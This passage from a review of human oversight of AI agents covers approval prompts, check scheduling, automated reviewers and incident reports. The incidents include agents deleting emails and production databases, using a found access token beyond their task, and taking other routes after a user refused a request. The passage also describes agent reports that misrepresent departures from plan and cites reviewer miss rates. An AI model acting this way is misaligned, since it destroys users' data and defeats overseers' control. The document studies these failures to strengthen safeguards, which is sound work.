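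The volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, since half of the requests were unsafe. If the same rates held in ordinary work where 2% of requests were unsafe, the consequence screen would stop about six more harmful actions per 1,000 prompts than the short description. It would also cause about 57 more needless refusals and add nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or disclosures of customer data, but not for every file edit.

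The consequence screen gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the consequence screen. The screen also relies on software to work out the consequence correctly, and in a separate test the software detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the approver may see a clear and reassuring screen. The researchers suggest testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

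The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut attacked runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed benign tasks fell from 104 to 100.

### Where the displayed facts come from

The consequence screen draws on a record of the agent's tool calls, not on the agent's own account of its work. To measure how much such accounts leave out, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in a collection of 5,851 developers' sessions with coding agents. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

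A useful summary has to leave things out, and few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that when agents departed further from their plans, their reports resembled the plan more than the work. A user who approved the plan and then reads the report may wrongly conclude that the agent followed the plan.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display can also make people too confident. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI's record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Only half of the people whose agent guessed the price noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

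The researchers next tried different summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the two summaries were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, with highlights and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance.

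The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. What changed was their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Ordinary display | Display with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

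With the ordinary display, people were less confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both. These averages come from very few decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The volunteers who used the consequence screen did not show this problem, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than that of the volunteers who used the log. The difference between the displays may explain this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. The consequence screen presented recorded events and left the verdict to the person. However, the tasks also differed. One group reviewed finished work and the other judged pending actions, so neither study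 shows whether removing the ticks would have helped.

The effort of checking may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A sentence about where an attachment came from can make checking that easy, but a long record of clicks and screenshots may not, even with highlights.

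### How often to check a ten-step task

Designers also have to decide when to ask the user to check an agent's work. Many agents let the user check only the final result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use such agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and looked through the steps for the first mistake.

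Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to pause for a check:

1. The agent carries out a series of steps, each with some probability of being right. After the first error, the model counts every later step as wrong too.
2. At a check, the user compares the current state with what they expected. If it is right, all the steps so far count as verified.
3. If it is wrong, the user returns to the last verified point and inspects one step at a time until they find the first error.
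4. The user explains the correction, and the agent redoes that step and the ones after it.

The model assigns a time to each activity and calculates the expected total time for each possible next check. It starts at the end of the task, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the fastest schedule.

An agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time completes all ten correctly in only 35% of runs. This example assumes that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. These figures are similar to those Zhou and colleagues used for image editing. The table applies their formula to five schedules. It leaves out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same on average for every schedule.

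| When the user checks | Expected extra time |
|---|---|
| After step 10 only | 96 seconds |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 73 seconds |
| After steps 4, 7 and 10 | 72 seconds |
| After every second step | 83 seconds |
| After every step | 126 seconds |

Checking only at the end is slow because an error in step 2 means redoing nine steps, but checking after every step is even slower because most checks find nothing wrong. Two checks are almost as good as three, so the exact schedule matters less than avoiding the extremes. If some steps are less reliable than others, the model puts more checks around the less reliable steps.

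Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants finished in an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Most participants (39 of 48, or 81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. The comparison used only runs with a planted error, although the researchers estimate that the agent would complete about a third of such tasks without an error. In those runs, the extra checks would only have added time, so the average saving in real use would probably be smaller.

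More reliable agents need fewer checks in this model. For a 16-step task with 99% reliability at each step, the best schedule is a single check at the end.

### Why the fastest schedule can be unsafe

The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. If step 6 of the ten-step task sends an email, the fastest schedule in the table, with checks after steps 4, 7 and 10, has its second check after the email has gone. Checking after steps 5 and 10 takes one second longer on average but lets the user stop the email. With a very reliable agent, the model would drop every check except the one at the end, after the email has gone.

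An irreversible step therefore needs a check before it, even if the check lengthens the schedule. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the possible loss, as in the earlier break-even formula, not on how long it takes to redo the work. Zhou and colleagues leave such losses to future research and suggest studying checks that are compulsory for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

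The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise an error. In 5 of the 40 runs that the researchers watched before building the model, people failed to identify an error. Because the user treats every step before a check as verified, missing an error there means that if something goes wrong later, they start looking for the cause in the wrong place. Users who caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would often treat an error as verified.

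Frequent checks also create an opening for attackers. Turan warns of flooding attacks, which exploit a reviewer's limited capacity with a mass of requests.

### Reviewing the plan or watching the work

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites. They differed in how much the user delegated and how closely the user stayed involved. The 48 participants worked on live websites, where agents could run into problems that a simulation might leave out.

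Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies didn't improve people's chances of stopping such an action nearly as much once it was visible. Reviewing a plan may therefore work mainly by preventing misunderstandings before the agent starts. People's ability to intervene also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment, so having a stop button was not enough on its own. No strategy scored best on every measure of people's opinions.

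A plan helps more than the general rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, perhaps because it is specific to one task. Those rules stopped less overreach than asking about every action did. Choosing "ask" for spending money doesn't settle whether the agent should make any particular purchase, but a user who reads the plan "book the cheapest direct flight, then buy a lounge pass" can delete the lounge pass before the agent begins.

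### Making people think before they answer

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, requires some thought before a person can accept what the AI proposes. Medicine and aviation already used the idea, in checklists and in pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI assistance in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with designs that included delaying the AI's suggestion or making people ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

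Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. These methods worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to approve without reading.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students in a university course wrote a short research proposal and then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. One, for example, recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief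 reason for each decision.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be chance, but it means the students who gave reasons weren't simply rejecting more of everything. Requiring a reason for both answers may have helped. If only rejections had needed one, students could have saved effort by accepting. An approval prompt that asks users to explain only their refusals would encourage rubber-stamping in the same way.

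Many of the reasons were shallow. One student accepted the dubious theory because "extra evidence [is] always nice", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for every flawed suggestion. Excluding those who accepted everything, students who had to give reasons took about five minutes over the eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for the others, so the experiment can't show whether they chose better because they had to put an argument into words or because they spent longer deciding.

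Prompting people to think about a plan had less effect. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

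People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and Ghosh and colleagues concluded that this exercise reduced overreliance the most. These people did significantly better than those who considered changes to a step, but not significantly better than those who clicked "Proceed". An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found lower odds of accurate feedback among those who looked for assumptions than in the control group. Participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted more flawed plans than any other group.

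The difference between the two experiments may come from what people had to think about. Each student had to justify a particular decision, while a participant in the other experiment could name an assumption behind one step of a plan without looking at the step that contained the error. For an agent's action, a specific question such as "Why should this file go to this person?" is more likely to help than a general request to reflect.

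None of these experiments made people wait or type a confirmation before approving an agent's action. The closest evidence on typing is the hospital trial in which doctors re-entered the patient's details, but they were checking their own orders.

Writing a reason for every prompt would be hard to keep up. At the students' pace, fifty decisions would take about half an hour with reasons and 13 minutes without, and people would probably start pasting in the same phrase. Requiring a reason only for irreversible actions would be more practical. If these make up 0.8% of an agent's actions, the share Anthropic found on its public API, a user whose agent takes 500 actions daily would have to write about four reasons a day.

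## What usage data, interviews and incidents show about approval in deployed agents

Participants in an experiment have to answer the researchers' prompts, but people who use an agent for their own work can set it to ask less often, and many do. Studies of deployed agents therefore need to find out both how people answer the requests they see and how many actions they never review.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

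Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepted that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Like the override rate for hospital alerts, an approval rate doesn't show whether people are reading the prompts. The share of harmful actions they catch can be at most their refusal rate divided by the share of prompts that request harmful actions. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts could be catching every harmful action if one prompt in 100 requests one, but would be missing at least 70% of them if one in ten does. Anthropic's figures don't include how many prompts requested harmful actions, so this maximum is unknown. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of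 inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

As approvals rose from 93% to 97% of prompts, refusals fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, but the models also improved during those months, and a better agent proposes fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic may also have counted differently in the two posts.

The settings people choose are more worrying than the approval rate. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter permits almost as much as allowing every command, because an agent can write a Python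 program that does whatever a restricted command would do. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the bypassed sessions, users are never asked to approve an action, so the approval step catches nothing. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

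Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so their habit of approving commands hasn't spread to plans. But the figure doesn't show that they should refuse more commands, because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. At that rate, each accepted plan takes about 1.6 drafts on average, which looks like ordinary editing. If that editing removes bad ideas early, users should have less reason to refuse the commands that follow.

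### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt the agent more often than new users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

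Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions supports that reading, since they should have fallen if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention. But some of the rise would happen even if people paid no more attention than before, because users who have turned on auto-approval must interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve every step can refuse one. The study doesn't add refusals and interruptions together, so the total number of interventions could have fallen. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

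The increase in interruptions among experienced users is also small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same data, says these users "don't intervene much more often". About 91% of their turns ran without an interruption. Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so intervening less may have been quite reasonable.

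It's also unclear how well the most experienced users represent everyone else. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to give the agent autonomy from the start.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that people monitor Claude mainly to get the work done. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons.

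Monitoring works well for catching an agent that spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but much less well for stopping an irreversible action, which may be over before the user reads the line announcing it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and a deletion takes a small fraction of that time.

The study classified 0.8% of 998,481 sampled API tool calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. Claude did the classifying, and some of the calls were probably tests with no real effect. Human involvement was harder to classify. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the sampled calls, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Involvement was also less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

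### Whether developers really monitor their agents

Interviews give some reason to doubt that monitoring has replaced approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it.

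Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the same large company as the researchers. A year later, Salerno and colleagues got different results from interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the work when necessary, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and some may well do both, depending on the task.

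Developers also take shortcuts when they review an agent's work afterwards. In the earlier interviews, they often judged the work by the agent's plan and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Relying on the plan is risky because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, agents' reports tend to resemble the plan most when the work has departed from it. Developers were also more inclined to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

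### What people say they do with a prompt

Of the survey respondents, 107 answered questions about permission requests:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
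| They approve by default | 20.6% |

The first two rows describe a sensible way to handle many prompts. A user who approves requests to read files without checking them but reviews each deletion could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the harmful ones. Most respondents (82.2%) also said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

People may be less selective than they say. The survey respondents were volunteers, who probably care about permissions more than most people do, and nobody observed them at work. Of these respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Yan's experiment, however, most of the people who had asked to be consulted about private information then let the assistant read their private messages. They were different people, from outside the software industry, but their behavior is a reason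 to doubt that the survey respondents would always refuse access.

The interviews help explain why attention slips. One practitioner said reading every request would defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work. A third stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Fewer prompts would help the first person and perhaps the third, but someone with a three-hour deadline may skip even a single well-designed prompt.

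Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user wanted to prevent. One interviewee was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on, apparently by another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had meant to set. Most users want an agent to find a safer alternative after a refusal. But a user who denies access to a password file may mean "don't read this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a plain "deny" button doesn't show which. A study that counts every refusal as a harmful action stopped may therefore overstate how much harm the approval step prevents.

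### Public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of harm or risk from AI agents, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet led to either. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

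Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, someone approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. Six reports must therefore involve both problems.

The two problems are connected, though, because uninformative prompts give people a reason to switch them off. Restrictions that block useful work do the same. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

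These counts can't show how well approval works overall, because people post about losing a folder but rarely post about reading a prompt and clicking "deny". The reports also don't show how many people ran agents without prompts and came to no harm. They are more useful for showing how severe the damage can be. Among cases with harm or a demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to recover from.

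### An instruction to ask and a step that enforces it

People can make an agent ask before it acts in two ways. A user can write an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything", which the agent reads along with the rest of its context (the text it works from) and normally follows. The pause then depends on the model following the instruction. Alternatively, the software that runs the agent's tool calls can hold a deletion until the user responds. The call then stays on hold whatever the model does, as long as the agent has no other way to delete the file.

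Of the 290 reports, 56 involved instructions that the agent didn't follow. It ignored the instruction in 38 and lost it in 28, with some overlap. An agent can lose an instruction when a session gets too long for its context. The software then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary may leave the instruction out. The researchers point out that a more obedient model wouldn't fix this, because the instruction is no longer in its context.

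In February 2026, an AI agent apparently deleted emails without its user's approval. The user, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records repeated commands to stop.

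Yue's instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In posts quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. Nothing in her account suggests an enforced approval step. She had only asked the agent to wait, and a test on a small inbox could not have revealed the weakness of relying on that request.

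### Two deleted databases

Later that month, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind an online course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to run Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the agent.

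Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied over the files from his old computer. The agent switched to the old list without his noticing, and that list described the live platform. It wrote that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. He thought that sounded logical and let it run the command, which deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours later.

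Terraform normally requires a person to type "yes" before it destroys anything, but by Grigorev's account this command ran with automatic approval. A prompt showing only the command probably would not have prevented the deletion, since he had read the agent's announcement and agreed with it. Earlier in the evening, a list of a command's effects had alerted him. A similar list before the deletion, with the live database on it, might well have alerted him again. He was also monitoring the agent much as Anthropic describes, and he caught one mistake but missed the next.

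Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The agent writes a plan, he reviews it, and he runs any destructive command himself. This goes further than an approval step, because nothing happens if he forgets to review the plan.

In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026). The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found an access token (a kind of password for programs) on the user's machine and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface.

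People normally delete databases through Railway's website, where they have to confirm the deletion and then have 48 hours to change their mind. The programming interface had neither safeguard and carried out the request at once. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the agent's work required. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Abdelwahab blames both the missing safeguard and the agent's loose interpretation of its task. Railway has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the post is frank about what the interface allowed.

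### How an approval step can have gaps

The PocketOS agent did an unusual amount of damage, but its way around the safeguard was not unusual, because an enforced step covers only the routes that its designers thought of. In 77 of the 290 file reports, an agent could use shell commands to do something that a rule on its other tools would have restricted. For example, a user might block the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file, but the agent could still print it with a shell command.

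Other people's instructions can also weaken an approval step. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million "skills", which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. They estimate that about one skill in 17 contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as "push without confirmation", and that about 70% of these lines apply unconditionally. The estimate is approximate because it relies on a classifier that found 61% of the loosening lines in a test set, and about 30% of its flags were wrong. In a sample that people checked, lines that tightened oversight were almost three times as common as lines that loosened it.

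Most of the loosening lines are probably meant to let a routine job run without interruption. But people copy skills widely, and 2.4% of the groups of near-identical skills with such lines account for half of the copies. A user may therefore load such a skill without knowing that it tells the agent not to ask for approval.

A line like this can cancel an instruction such as Yue's, since both are only text that the model may or may not follow. It can also bypass some enforced steps. The most common kind of loosening line tells the agent to add an option such as "--yes" to a command, which makes the program skip its confirmation prompt. Terraform's confirmation prompt has the same weakness, because whoever writes the command can turn it off. A check in the software that runs the agent's tool calls is harder to bypass, provided the agent can't change that software's settings.

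## Tests of automated reviewers and of making actions reversible

An enforced check can hold an agent's tool call while another model, rather than a person, decides whether it should run. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It is now the default mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so new users get an automated reviewer unless they choose another mode.

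### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode so that most actions pass before the reviewing model looks at them:

1. Rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user has narrowly allowed. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go through, because the user can review them with version control.
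3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a model that answers yes or no without reasoning and blocks when in doubt.
4. If this fast filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If Claude is running unattended, the run ends instead.

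The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Human approvers lack this protection, since they usually read the agent's account first. But the reviewer also misses useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job to cancel, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

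The hardest part is working out what the user has authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and Claude tries to delete a batch of them from a shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

The error rates of 0.4% and 17% mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's first published tests, from March 2026, which also show what the slower check adds:

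| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the system usable by reducing how often it blocks legitimate actions. At the fast filter's rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 legitimate actions, compared with 5,000 at the final rate. However, adding the slower check also lets through more than twice as much overreach.

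The 17% rests on only 52 cases, so the plausible range is about 9% to 30% by a standard calculation. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't resolve some of these cases, because the user's messages don't contain the answer. They also pointed out in April 2026 that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code and Cursor have since made a model's judgment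 the default for many actions, although both can still ask the user.

The outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions focused on such cases. That test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. More than a third of the 253 actions examined were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checks. Of the 160 actions it did check, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the legitimate ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

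Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Most everyday requests are less ambiguous than the ones they tested, so the 81% doesn't predict how much harm gets through in ordinary use. But it does show that a reviewer with a low average error rate can still be nearly useless on one type of request.

Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and the changes that followed cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real work.

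### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

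This is weaker evidence than the experiment in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands and testers caught 13.6%, because users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Someone who works on live databases may stick with manual approval because the work is risky, and their sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. People who chose auto mode may also have been more experienced.

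The published percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage could still have more seriously harmful sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto ones. The percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and about seven under auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its percentages. It could settle which mode leads to more serious harm by turning auto mode on for a random half of new accounts and counting serious harm across all their sessions.

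Cursor has a similar reviewer, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find another way after a block, so the user is interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Cursor's can open files before deciding, for instance to see what a script contains.

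These figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, but not that it blocks the right actions, since a reviewer that blocked 4% of actions at random would interrupt people just as rarely. Cursor's team tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, plus invented cases of serious harm, but Gomes and McPeak do not report how often it blocked the actions it should have.

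### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer that reads only the command can miss harm in a script that the command runs, just as a person can when shown an uninformative prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Caper, a reviewer that checks what a command does before deciding whether to allow it.

Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives a model a short report of the effects along with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

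Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent could do harm, and on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
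| Harmless twins wrongly blocked | Not applicable | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, which suit Caper well. They also ran auto mode with other companies' models as agent and reviewer, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

A comparison within Caper is more convincing because it uses the same reviewing model throughout. Without the report of effects, the model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm but did not change that rate. Showing it the real effects cut the rate to 1.0%, which suggests that the model had blocked harmless commands largely because it lacked reliable information about their effects.

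A trial run takes only a few seconds, but it has to stay inside the isolated workspace, so Caper cuts off the network. A trial run can show which files a script would delete, but it can't test sending an email, because a sent email can't be taken back.

### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Caper decides on each command straight away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* instead presents YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent work as usual but keeps all its changes out of the user's real files until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

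The researchers tested this with 11 routine-looking tasks that did hidden damage, such as running a code formatter that also deleted documents. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it took the damage for part of the job, as when a script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS was still holding those changes, so the user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user first.

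YoloFS also required fewer responses from the user, averaging 0.4 per task on 112 routine file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The success rate was about the same.

The agent undid damage less reliably in Wu and colleagues' larger test, which used a different model. It rolled back its changes in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, and 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. The user's final review therefore matters a great deal, but neither study measured how well people do it. People may accept a long list of changed files as readily as they would click "Allow".

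Holding changes also can't undo a disclosure. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords.

### Drafts, delays and limited access

YoloFS resembles the double opt-in for doorstep sales, because nothing takes effect unless the user comes back and confirms. The nearest counterpart to a cooling-off right is delayed execution with a chance to cancel. For example, Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a database, and the deletion goes ahead unless the user cancels it.

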